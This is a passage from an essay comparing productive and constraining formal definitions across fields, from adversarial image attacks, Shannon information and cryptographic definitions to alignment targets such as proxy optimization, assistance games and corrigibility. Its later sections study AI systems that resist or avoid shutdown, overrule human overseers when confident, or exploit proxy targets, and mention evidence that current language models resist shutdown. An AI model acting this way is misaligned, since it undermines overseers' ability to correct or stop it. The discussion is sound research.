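In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier give the wrong label. Researchers soon agreed on a formal version of the problem. An attacker receives an ordinary image x with correct label y and may add any change δ whose size, measured by a fixed formula called a norm, is at most ε. The classifier f should make the following probability as low as possible:

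P(f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε)

In one common version, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used essentially these rules, and argued that the rules did not match any real threat. They couldn't find a convincing example of a real attacker who had to make undetectable changes to a given image. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture, because their viewers don't mind. Spammers can design an image from scratch, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

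The usual norms are also a poor proxy for what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many colour values a lot. Other changes with the same norm can make a picture look obviously damaged.

Progress was hard to measure even under these simple rules. Finding the worst allowed change generally takes too much computation, so researchers tested each defence by searching for changes that would defeat it. A defence could look strong just because the search had failed. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later proved weaker than their inventors had reported.

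Some defences come with a proof. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues added random noise to many copies of an image and took the classifier's most common label as the result. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no small change to the original image can alter the result. On a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was guaranteed to label 49% of the images correctly under any change up to a certain size. But a change of that size, spread evenly over a typical photograph, moves each colour value by only about a third of one step on the 255-step scale.

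Defences have made some progress. On the small pictures that Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments with random labels, the best-known defence of 2018 was right about 45% of the time when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8. By 2024, the best defence was right about 74% of the time. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% right without an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

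Some researchers think the problems their field has moved on to are worse. People now try to stop language models from producing harmful text, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge. There is also no natural limit on what an attacker may write. The goal of machine unlearning has also become vaguer. Unlearning originally meant changing a model so that nobody could distinguish it from one that had never seen a particular training example, and there are exact ways to do this. Developers now want models to forget whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons, while still knowing biology, and nobody has an equally precise definition of that.

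Gilmer and colleagues wanted security researchers to study more realistic attackers. Rando and colleagues agree that work on real vulnerabilities is valuable, but for scientific understanding they recommend well-defined problems like the old one, resistance to small changes. They consider this resistance necessary but not sufficient for real security. They also discuss the opposite view, that the field has stopped working on toy problems and begun to tackle the real one.

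The old definition seems to have been useful for showing that defences didn't work. With a vaguer goal, the inventors of those 18 defences could have argued that the attacks didn't count. But the definition was a poor guide to which defences people needed, and many researchers who used it said they were working on security.

### Increasing returns in development economics

In the 1940s, development economists argued that a modern factory may be profitable only if other industries modernize too, because it needs their workers as customers. The argument then dropped out of economics because nobody could model large firms. In 1989, Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published a model that included such firms. Krugman presents a simple version, which we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose there are 100 workers for each kind of good. With traditional methods, each worker earns $1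 by making one unit, which sells for $1. A modern factory needs 40 workers before it can make anything, plus 0.4 workers for each unit. It must pay each worker $1.40 to attract them.

1. **One industry modernizes.** It still sells only about 100 units, for $100. It needs 80 workers, who cost $112, so it loses $12.
2. **Every industry modernizes.** The same 100 workers now make 150 units of each good and earn $140. Wages and profits together are enough to buy all 150 units, so each factory makes a profit of $10.

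In the model, a country can stay poor even though everyone would gain if all its industries modernized together. The model allows only one modern producer of each good, which removes the difficult question of how large firms compete. That producer can't charge more than $1, because traditional producers would undercut it.

The model also showed that the trap exists only within a range of wages, whereas the verbal argument had made it sound inevitable. If the modern wage were below $1.25, a factory would be profitable on its own, and if it were above $1.50, factories would lose money even if every industry modernized. Measurement is needed to tell whether real countries fall between these two wages.

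Krugman gives some good evidence that economists chose ideas partly by whether they could model them. Arthur Lewis proposed in 1954 that poor countries have a surplus of farm workers who can move to industry. Krugman considered this idea less interesting than the argument about factories, and he thought the evidence for it was weak. But it didn't require economies of scale, so economists could model it, and they wrote a great many papers about it.

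His explanation of the delay is less convincing. He writes that economists in the 1950s lacked the necessary tricks, but also that the 1989 model is so simple that someone could apparently have written it in 1955. He suggests that the economists who liked simple models were still working on perfect competition, while those who cared about large factories had lost patience with models. If so, lack of interest contributed to the delay as much as lack of technique did.

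Krugman also denies that the original theory failed for empirical or ideological reasons. Many critics of development economics in the 1970s and 1980s did object on such grounds, blaming government planning for slow growth in poor countries. Krugman (1992) conceded that people had used the field to justify "some highly destructive economic policies". But by his account the theory was already declining in the late 1950s, so the later backlash can't have started that decline, though it may help explain why few economists wanted the theory back.

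Other critics dispute that formal models rescued the field. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, mocks the suggestion that the field's founders should simply have been more rigorous. The economist Erik Reinert argues that long periods of prosperity in rich countries lead economists towards abstract theories that are irrelevant to poor countries. Like Krugman, he wants increasing returns back in economics, but he sees abstraction as the cause of the problem. Krugman and Reinert both have a point, because the demand for formal models drove increasing returns out of the field and a model later made the idea respectable again.

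The delay lasted about thirty years. In that time, the view of the economy that left out increasing returns spread from universities to the World Bank and influenced policy in poor countries. Krugman doubts that anyone can tell whether a better theory would have led to better policies.

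## What separated the productive formalizations from the constraining ones?

Any single success has several features that could explain it. We can test each explanation by looking for failures that had the same feature or successes that lacked it. Seven features are worth testing.

- **Convergence.** People who start from different ideas arrive at equivalent definitions.
- **Uniqueness.** The arguments for the definition leave only one candidate.
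- **Task theorem.** The defined quantity is provably what limits or permits something people need to do.
- **Separable omissions.** Researchers know what the definition leaves out and can deal with it separately.
- **Exposure.** Experience could show that the definition is wrong.
- **Rivals.** Some people keep using other approaches.
- **Domain.** People use the definition only for its original purpose.

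| Case | Outcome | Convergence | Uniqueness | Task theorem | Separable omissions | Exposure | Rivals | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Productive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Shannon's information | Productive | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Differential privacy | Productive | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Expected utility | Mixed | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
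| Arrow's framework | Mixed | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| PAC learning | Mixed | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| LQG control | Repaired | No | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| k-anonymity | Replaced | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small image changes | Disputed | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

Separable omissions match the outcomes best, followed by task theorems. But nine famous cases are a small sample, and the ratings rely on hindsight. We may have rated an omission as separable partly because someone later separated it.

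### Agreement between definitions

Logicians were right to be impressed when very different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, but the history of randomness shows that such agreement can guarantee little. Mathematicians wanted to explain why an endless string of ones is not random, even though it is as probable as any other sequence of coin tosses. They first tried calling a sequence random if it passes every statistical test. No sequence passes them all, because every sequence y fails the test "is different from y."

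In 1966, Per Martin-Löf allowed only tests that a computer program can carry out. As Finzi and colleagues recount, this proved equivalent to definitions that look quite different. In one, no gambler can profit by betting on the digits. In another, no program much shorter than the sequence's first n digits can print them:

K(x₁x₂…xₙ) ≥ n − c for every n

Here K is the length of the shortest program that prints the digits, and c is a fixed number.

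All these definitions ignore how long a test takes. Under any of them, no program can produce a random sequence. Cryptographers needed programs whose output could pass for random, so in the early 1980s they required a sequence to pass only the tests that run in polynomial time. Mathematicians still use Martin-Löf's definition, but cryptographers could not have learned from its many equivalents that it was wrong for their purpose, because those definitions ignore running time too.

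PAC learning is a similar case. Vapnik and Chervonenkis in Moscow and Valiant in the United States developed accounts that fit together closely, and both covered the worst possible distribution of data. Convergence isn't necessary for a definition to succeed either, since differential privacy succeeded even though it wasn't equivalent to any earlier definition of privacy.

### Wentworth's argument against ad-hoc definitions

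John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* that we should expect a definition to hold up in new situations only if our reasons for it rule out the alternatives. The argument begins with an invented story. In the early twentieth century, people want to measure how much information one quantity contains about another. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient, ρ², which has some sensible properties:

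- If there is no information, ρ² is zero.
- If ρ² is one, each quantity tells us everything about the other.
- X tells us as much about Y as Y tells us about X.

Correlation is also easy to calculate. An engineer at Bell Telephone has to design a secure communication system for the military, in which the signals outsiders can see must contain no information about the secret messages. The engineer makes sure that the signals and the messages have zero correlation. A few years later, a colonel reports that the enemy has been reading the messages, because signals can be uncorrelated with messages and still contain information about them.

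A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the visible signal X is −2, −1, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4, and the secret is Y = X², which is 1 or 4. The correlation is zero if the covariance is zero, and the covariance is

E[XY] − E[X]E[Y] = E[X³] − E[X]E[X²] = 0 − 0 × 2.5 = 0

because the positive and negative values cancel. Yet anyone who squares the signal knows the secret. The mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is the whole secret.

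The engineers could require that X² and Y be uncorrelated, then sin X and Y, and so on, but the design would soon become very complicated. In the story, Shannon tells them to make the mutual information zero instead, and the enemy can no longer read the messages so easily.

Wentworth thinks the mistake was to choose ρ² for reasons that fit many other formulas equally well. For instance, the squared correlation between eˣ and eʸ has all three properties. Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, compared the reasons for a definition to equations, and the definition to their solution. If the equations have many solutions, we have no reason to expect the one we picked to have other properties we want, such as keeping messages secret. Shannon's argument has only one solution, mutual information, which is the average number of bits we save in sending X if the receiver already knows Y. If mutual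 information lacks a property we expected, our expectation was mistaken.

Correlation has also misled people in real cases. *Terence's Stuff* (2012), a column from the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, describes data that fell mostly along the edges of a square when plotted. The researchers concluded that Pearson's coefficient was "a very bad measure". The column also mentions that C. P. Winsor started a Society for the Suppression of the Correlation Coefficient.

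Uniqueness doesn't guarantee a good definition, though. The axioms of expected utility leave only one form for a person's preferences, yet many people make the same choices as Allais, which violate the axioms. Wentworth's argument allows for this, because one of the intuitions behind the axioms could be wrong. But it doesn't help us decide whether to give up an axiom or change our choices, which is what Savage and Allais disagreed about. In Arrow's case, no method of combining individual rankings satisfies all the conditions. If we drop the condition against dictators, the remaining conditions allow only dictatorships, which nobody wants.

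A definition can also seem unique when it isn't. In 1997, Phillip Rogaway and three colleagues adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption for two people who share a key. In *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions* (2012), Rogaway recalls that this seemed the only reasonable approach. He now prefers a definition in which the user supplies a new value with each message, so that encryption needs no randomness, and an attacker can't forge messages. Programmers find it easier to correctly use encryption methods that meet this definition, and Wi-Fi networks use one. The 1997 definition was still productive, so uniqueness isn't necessary either.

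### What a real eavesdropper can use

Making mutual information zero would protect the colonel's messages, but the success of ordinary ciphers shows that it asks for more than secrecy requires.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information for an observer who can use only a certain family V of prediction methods. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average penalty the observer can achieve when predicting Y without help, where the penalty is the logarithm of 1 over the probability they gave to the true value. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average penalty when they can also see X. The usable information is then

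I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information. If the observer can only fit a straight line, with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, it is ρ² multiplied by the variance of Y. So both measures in Wentworth's story, mutual information and correlation, are special cases of the same formula, and which one is appropriate depends on what the observer can compute. Real eavesdroppers can do more than fit straight lines, but they can't compute everything. In the example above, an eavesdropper limited to straight lines learns nothing from the signal, but one who can also square numbers learns the whole secret.

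Usable information also lacks symmetry, the third property on Pearson's list. If X is a pair of large primes and Y is their product, an observer with realistic computing power can learn much more about Y from X than about X from Y. Symmetry holds only if we ignore limits on computation, and so does the claim that Shannon's argument leaves just one measure.

### A theorem about a task

Shannon did prove that his formula for entropy was unique. He required a measure of uncertainty to change smoothly with the probabilities, and to increase with the number of options when all are equally likely. He also required that splitting a choice into two stages make no difference. For example, we can choose among options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 by first tossing a coin, then half the time making a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3:

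H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

In bits, this is 1.46 = 1 + 0.46. Apart from the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that meets all three conditions. But Shannon called this theorem "in no way necessary for the present theory" and relied on his coding theorems instead.

Wentworth's argument for mutual information is also about a task, sending a message in as few bits as possible. That probably explains its success better than uniqueness does. The axioms of expected utility single out a formula just as firmly, but they don't prove that following it achieves anything a person independently wants. The money-pump arguments try to fill this gap, but work well only for some of the axioms.

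A task theorem can still concern the wrong task. The VC dimension determines whether a learner can succeed on every distribution, but people training neural networks needed to succeed only on real data. LQG theory gives the best controller for a machine that exactly matches the theory's model, but few machines do.

Some definitions lead to a lot of research before they have much practical use. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, introduced in 1985. Suppose Peggy wants to convince Victor that two networks are identical except for the labels on their points, without revealing how the labels match. She copies one network with new random labels. Victor tosses a coin to pick one of the two originals, and Peggy shows how its labels match the copy's. If the originals differ, she fails at least half the time, so her chance of passing 100 rounds is less than one in 10³⁰. Victor learns nothing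 else, because he could have produced matching copies like these himself. By 2012 thousands of papers had discussed zero-knowledge proofs, but Rogaway judged that they had had little effect on practice. Cryptocurrencies have since used them to hide payment details.

### Lakatos and Werndl on definitions shaped by proofs

In pure mathematics, a theorem that people want to prove can play the same part as a practical task. Lakatos's main example was Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces:

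V − E + F = 2

In Euler's formula, the number of vertices of a polyhedron minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside has twice as many of each, so the result is 4. Mathematicians could keep the formula by insisting that a hollow cube is not a real polyhedron. Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the hollow cube and add the condition that step needs to the definition.

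Lakatos complained that textbooks separate such definitions from their "proof-ancestors", so readers meet a complicated definition with no hint of the problem it solved. *Degeneration and Entropy* (Chua, 2022) develops this complaint into two warning signs: researchers introduce a concept without justifying it, or they generalize one without solving any problem that people had.

Werndl studied definitions of randomness in ergodic theory and found that only one was shaped by a proof in Lakatos's sense. Mathematicians justified the others in three ways: they captured an informal idea about the natural world, were equivalent to a condition that mathematicians already valued, or removed a redundant part of an older definition. The same definition could have several justifications. Werndl argues that Lakatos could have found such variety in the subjects of his own examples. She also thinks a vague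 idea can have several good definitions with no clear best one.

Confusing these justifications can cause mistakes. Werndl describes philosophers who tried to explain one technical definition as an intuitive picture of randomness, when mathematicians had adopted it because it was equivalent to an older definition and easier to work with.

Werndl's account of mathematical practice is better, but Lakatos's kind of justification may be more reassuring in a young field, because a definition that a valued proof needs has at least one use. A definition that only captures an informal idea may not have any, as with Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of meaning.

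### Two traps, and working from several uses

Shimi, who trained in theoretical computer science, describes two traps in formalizing a confusing idea. One is to rush to a mathematical definition and then study the definition instead of the idea. Shimi admits making this mistake with goal-directedness (behaving as if pursuing a goal), and Wentworth's essay grew out of their discussion of it. The other trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, such as elegance and generality. If an elegant model leaves out a crucial detail of the idea, a messier one that includes it is better. Shimi adds that people from fields where formal models are rare, such as philosophy, may need the opposite advice.

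The cases include both traps. Researchers wrote dozens of papers on defending classifiers against small image changes before many of them asked which attackers would be limited to such changes. Control engineers assumed linear equations and quadratic costs largely because doing so made the best controller easy to compute.

Wentworth recommends starting from at least three uses of a concept, as different as possible, and looking for a definition that serves them all. The cases partly support this. Sweeney designed k-anonymity mainly to stop people from matching records with a named list. If she had also started from a neighbour who knows Bob is in the table and a patient who visited two hospitals, she might have noticed its problems earlier. But Turing was trying to answer one question, and Shannon was thinking mainly of communication, so a single use can be enough if it's the right one.

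### What a definition leaves out

Shannon could set meaning aside because a telephone line has to carry any message, whatever it means. Turing's definition left out time, but later researchers could add it by counting a machine's steps. LQG theory left out errors in the model, which had to be included from the start because the controller reacts to them and can make them worse. A useful test is therefore whether acting on the formal solution will affect what the definition leaves out, and engineers could have applied this test to LQG before building anything.

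A definition's omissions can cause problems even when its author states them openly. Robbins told economists why they should stop comparing people's welfare, and they still lost the ability to say much about inequality. Valiant was also open that his guarantee covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training examples, but that didn't help developers whose systems received examples from a different one.

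Unstated assumptions are harder to fix because nobody sees them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, perhaps 160 bits long, and finding two files with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. Because there are more files than fingerprints, such pairs exist. A short program that prints one of them therefore also exists, although nobody knows how to write it. If "infeasible" means that no fast program can produce such a pair, no hash function can qualify. In 1987, Ivan Damgård concluded that theorists had to study families of hash functions instead of single ones.

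As a student, Rogaway thought this was beyond dispute. In 2006, he pointed out that theorists could avoid the problem by stating their theorems differently. Each theorem could give an explicit method for turning any attack on a system into two files with the same fingerprint, so that if nobody knows such a pair, nobody knows an attack.

An omission from a definition can slow a field even when it can be fixed without discarding the rest of the work. Early cryptographers adopted a rough standard, polynomial time, from complexity theory. Rogaway thinks this led theorists to neglect efficiency and shared-key encryption, and helped theorists and practitioners ignore each other. Yet researchers could usually restate the same theorems with actual numbers, and once they did, they noticed new questions.

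### Can a definition be wrong?

Lipton (2010) writes in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* that a definition can't be wrong, though it can be silly, but Rogaway thinks one can be wrong in the sense of failing to produce anything useful. Suppose we call a cipher secure if nobody can work out its key. A cipher that leaves every message unchanged would count as secure, because its output reveals nothing about the key. Cryptographers instead ask whether an attacker can distinguish the cipher from a random reshuffling of all possible blocks of text.

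Rogaway judges a definition mainly by the work it later inspires. That is sensible for a historian but less helpful to someone choosing a definition now, and a misleading definition can also inspire a lot of work. A precise definition at least makes some mistakes easy to find. In 2001, the US National Security Agency proposed a method for encrypting messages and preventing forgery. Rogaway broke it within a couple of hours, and thinks its designers hadn't understood the definition it was supposed to meet.

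Exposure to failure affects how long a bad definition lasts, but it doesn't separate good definitions from bad ones. K-anonymity was a bad definition that was very exposed, and attackers showed what was wrong with it within a few years. Economists took much longer to act on Allais's example, partly because they could treat violations of expected utility as mistakes. Development economists had even less chance of noticing a problem, since few people were studying the argument they had dropped.

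Rival methods and definitions help in a similar way. Control engineers could check LQG designs against the stability margins that their older methods provided, and factories kept using the simplex method although it failed the polynomial-time test. But computability succeeded without a rival, and Shannon's theory eclipsed MacKay's without any obvious loss to engineers. Keeping rivals in use protects a field if its main definition turns out to be flawed, but a definition can succeed without them.

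### Who did the damage?

Some of the harm in these cases came from people using a definition outside its original domain. To distinguish this from harm done by the definition itself, we can ask whether someone who used it exactly as its author proposed would have had the same trouble. With LQG and k-anonymity, they would have. A telephone engineer using Shannon's theory would not have had the problems that psychologists had with it, and Gold's theorem doesn't show that children have an innate grammar. People who expected large neural networks to fail were also mostly misusing a true theorem about the worst case. Expected utility is harder to classify, because almost from the beginning economists used it both to predict choices and to recommend them.

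Borrowing can also help a field. In 1958, Andrey Kolmogorov brought entropy into ergodic theory to settle whether two systems must be equivalent if a standard test, based on their spectra, can't tell them apart. Endless tosses of a fair coin and endless rolls of a fair die look the same under that test. But equivalent systems produce the same entropy per step, and the coin produces 1 bit while the die produces about 2.6, so they aren't equivalent. Kolmogorov's borrowing worked because it came with a new theorem about the new subject, while the psychologists had only experiments.

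E. T. Jaynes's use of entropy in physics is a more disputed case. Statistical mechanics explains heat through the motion of molecules. In 1957, Jaynes proposed choosing, from all the probability distributions consistent with what we know about a system, the one with the highest entropy. This gives the usual equations of statistical mechanics. Jaynes also interpreted entropy as a measure of our ignorance, and Chua argues that this interpretation was superfluous. The calculation is the same whether the probabilities describe our beliefs or the molecules, and our ignorance can't be what makes milk mix into coffee. This seems a fair criticism of the interpretation, but it doesn't make the borrowed mathematics any less useful.

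Authors can make misuse of a definition more or less likely by their choice of words. Shannon worried that people already used "information" too much. In a story attributed to Shannon, von Neumann advised him to call his measure "entropy" because nobody knows what entropy really is, so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate.

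## How do alignment's formal targets compare with the historical cases?

Nobody gains anything by finding an exception to Turing's account of a clerk. Cryptographers have a harder problem, because attackers search for any gap between a definition of secrecy and what people want to keep secret. Alignment researchers may face a similar problem, because a capable AI system given a formal target will search for whatever scores highest, including outcomes that meet the definition but that nobody wanted.

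### True Names

Wentworth illustrates the problem in *Why Agent Foundations?* with a story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for the number of nails, and heavy lumps of steel when they rewarded it for total weight.

Wentworth expects two problems if developers train an AI system on people's judgements of which outcomes are good. The system may learn to produce things that look good to the judges, like restaurant food designed for photographs. Or it may learn a goal that agrees with the judgements in training but not elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for having children and humans then invented condoms. In both cases, the results look fine at first but become bad once the system optimizes hard.

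Wentworth calls a definition that holds up under optimization pressure a True Name. The main example is zero mutual information, which protects secret messages however clever the enemy is. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is avoidable, and hopes to find equally robust definitions of human values, or of goals and optimization. To show that a definition is a True Name, researchers would need both proofs and experiments showing that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

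Some concepts may not have a True Name. The crab's body shape has evolved at least five times, so "crab" doesn't name a single branch of the tree of life, and no deeper fact settles whether a king crab counts as a crab. A precise theory can also be of little help. Physicists had good equations for the atoms in a protein long before anyone could reliably predict how proteins fold, and the program that succeeded, AlphaFold, learned from known structures.

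A defender of formal alignment targets can point out that heat and motion also looked hopelessly messy before anyone had a theory of them, but we remember those concepts because the search for a theory succeeded. Mutual information is also a favourable example, since engineers already described signals and noise with probabilities, while human values have no such agreed description.

Wentworth admits that people sometimes solve these problems without a definition. Competition and reputation produced decent nails before economists had a mathematical theory of markets. But in the meantime people also made disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption, and a mistake with a powerful AI system might be harder to correct.

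### When a target leaves something out

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, works through a small example of how a target can fail. Suppose we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and the true value of a situation is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources mean that

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

We start at x = 3 and y = 3, which has a value of 6. Beauty is hard to measure, so we tell an optimizer to maximize x alone. It can raise x a little at no cost to y, because we weren't using all our resources. After that, it has to give up beauty to get more happiness:

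| y | Largest possible x | True value, x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

The value rises at first, then falls well below its starting point. In the last row, the optimizer gives up one unit of beauty for 0.08 units of happiness. Maximizing the true value would have led to x = y = 3.32, with a value of 6.64.

The example illustrates a theorem that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020. If every feature of the world uses up resources, maximizing a proxy drives all the features it omits to their lowest possible values. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the optimizer can get a higher score by lowering it and using the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

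This isn't always harmful. If we had started at x = 2 and y = 2, the value would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth gives two conditions that distinguish the cases:

- **Minimal Balance.** In the best possible situation, at least one feature that the proxy ignores is above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then can't give the best result.
- **Actual Balance.** Some ignored feature is above its minimum now, and every possible situation in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing.

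Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the first satisfies Actual Balance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had used a different condition, which Neth criticizes because it rules out any limit on how bad things can get. Under that condition, their result shows only that optimization would do harm if the ignored features could fall far enough. None of these results shows how soon the harm begins.

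The model helps explain why some omissions in the historical cases were harmless. A more reliable telephone line doesn't make messages less meaningful, so Shannon could safely ignore meaning. Delay, which he also ignored, did get worse as engineers approached capacity, but they could see this and choose shorter blocks.

Neth considers a similar remedy for AI, which is to optimize a proxy until things start getting worse and then stop. This requires that we notice in time and that the system let us switch it off. Changing the proxy as we go could work even better in theory, but the proven method requires us to measure every feature that matters, and we only used a proxy because we couldn't measure them all.

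### The AI as a maximizer of expected utility

Many writers on alignment have assumed that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system would otherwise waste resources, much as a person with cyclic preferences can be led to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began (a "money pump"). They expected training, or the system's own efforts to improve itself, to remove such preferences. The assumption matters because a system with almost any utility function has some reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

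Elliott Thornley replied in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that none of the theorems people cite for this claim supports it. Representation theorems don't concern losing money, and money-pump arguments don't work against incomplete preferences, such as Ben's preferences about the jobs in law and music.

Wentworth and David Lorell answered that a system with incomplete preferences is like a committee whose members each have a veto. The members could all expect to do better by agreeing in advance not to veto some trades, so a capable system would tend to complete its preferences. This is a reasonable argument about incentives, but much weaker than a theorem about all capable agents.

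Rohin Shah had raised a different difficulty in 2018. If outcomes can be whole histories, "maximizes expected utility" rules out no behaviour. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it always twitches and 0 to all others. Economists met the same problem when they tried to rescue the independence axiom by redescribing outcomes. Predictions that AI will seek power therefore need further assumptions, such as that the AI's goals concern the future state of the world and are fairly simple.

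The axioms are also of little use as a target for developers. Neth points out that an AI system that obeys them "could still kill everyone", so learning that a system obeys them shouldn't reassure us.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the broader assumption that alignment means satisfying people's preferences. They argue that people often can't rank their values on one scale, and that a preference doesn't include the reasons behind it. They would rather align each system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A tutoring system, for example, should help students learn even when they would prefer to be given the answer.

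Expected utility had a mixed record in economics partly because no theorem showed that following it achieves anything people independently want. It has the same weakness in alignment. Allais could test economists' claims by offering people choices. Claims about the preferences of systems that don't exist yet are harder to test, though researchers can look for trends in current models. Zhi-Xuan's role-based standards avoid some of these problems but are much less exact, and people would still have to agree on what a good tutor does, for example.

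### Assistance games

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a target that accounts for our inability to write down what we want. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a payoff, but only the human knows what it is. The robot has to learn it from what the human does.

In 2017, they used this idea to explain why a robot might let people switch it off. Let U be the value of the robot's plan to the human, which the robot doesn't know. If it acts without asking, it expects E[U]. If it lets a human who knows U decide, it expects

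E[max(U, 0)]

which is never lower than E[U] or zero. Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average, but waiting is worth 6, because the human will block a bad plan.

The result depends on how reliable the robot thinks the human is. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait as long as e is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it should overrule anyone who is wrong more than 5% of the time. This is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified, but otherwise the robot ignores people when they most need to stop it. Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a robot can lose its reason to obey if programmers make mistakes in describing what humans might want.

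Later work found further exceptions. In 2024, Andrew Garber and colleagues examined a version of the assistance game in which the robot has seen things the human hasn't. Even with a perfectly rational human and shared goals, the best strategy sometimes involves the robot avoiding shutdown. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth added that an AI system might not value learning what people want, or might not expect to learn it by asking.

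Assistance games resemble LQG control. The theorems are true and the method is optimal if the model is right, but the robot's actions can make a modelling error worse. Control engineers dealt with model error by including it in the problem. Assistance games need a similar repair, such as a guarantee that covers many possible models of the human.

Assistance games were also hard to compute with for years. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues used them to train an assistant for building in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures its user wanted, and it significantly reduced the number of actions people needed. The experiment shows that assistance games can produce useful systems, but it doesn't test whether a system will accept shutdown when it is confident and wrong.

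### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Some researchers try to directly define a system's willingness to be corrected. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with its developers' attempts to correct it, and studied the simple case of a shutdown button. The system should shut down when someone presses the button, shouldn't stop people from pressing it or cause them to press it, and should otherwise do its job.

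"Corrigibility" considers adding a bonus to the system's utility if someone presses its shutdown button, just large enough to make up for the utility it loses by shutting down. The system then has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new system it creates. None of the proposals examined in the paper met all its requirements.

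Thornley later proved theorems showing that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to control whether the button is pressed, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thornley proposed dropping one of these conditions, completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), an agent has preferences between two possible futures only if it is shut down at the same time in both. It might prefer making five chairs to making three if it is shut down at noon either way, but it has no preference between making three chairs with shutdown at noon and making fifty with shutdown at midnight.

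Thornley proves that under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how its plans affect the chances of being shut down at different times. It compares plans only by how well they would go for each possible shutdown time, so it has no reason to use resources to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues have trained small agents to behave roughly this way in simple grid worlds. One worry is that an agent that ignores how long it is likely to run might also do too little to avoid accidents that would destroy it.

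In another 2025 proposal, Aran Nayebi gives a system five goals in strict order of importance. Deferring to people comes first and the assigned task comes last, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh disobedience. Nayebi proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in a version of Garber's game. But if attackers can modify the system arbitrarily, no method can determine in every case whether it will ever become incorrigible, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Nayebi shows that developers can still check the system's behaviour efficiently over a limited period.

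Other developers have relied on prose. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine human oversight and explains why, but doesn't define oversight mathematically. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it's unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth also thinks getting systems to accept shutdown is probably easier than finding an ideal proxy for our values.

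Work on corrigibility has benefited from formal definitions in the way social choice did. By proving that several plausible requirements conflict, researchers learned which one to give up. But they have not agreed on a definition. Thornley's agents are indifferent to when they are shut down, whereas Nayebi's prefer to obey. Even with a proof that an agent with certain preferences is safe, developers still have to train those preferences into a large neural network and check that they succeeded.

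### Combining many people's preferences

Developers usually train language models on the judgements of many people, who disagree. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argue that this makes alignment partly a problem of voting. Developers have to decide whose judgements to collect, in what form, and how to combine them.

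The standard method asks people which of two answers they prefer, then gives each answer a score r so that the predicted chance of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

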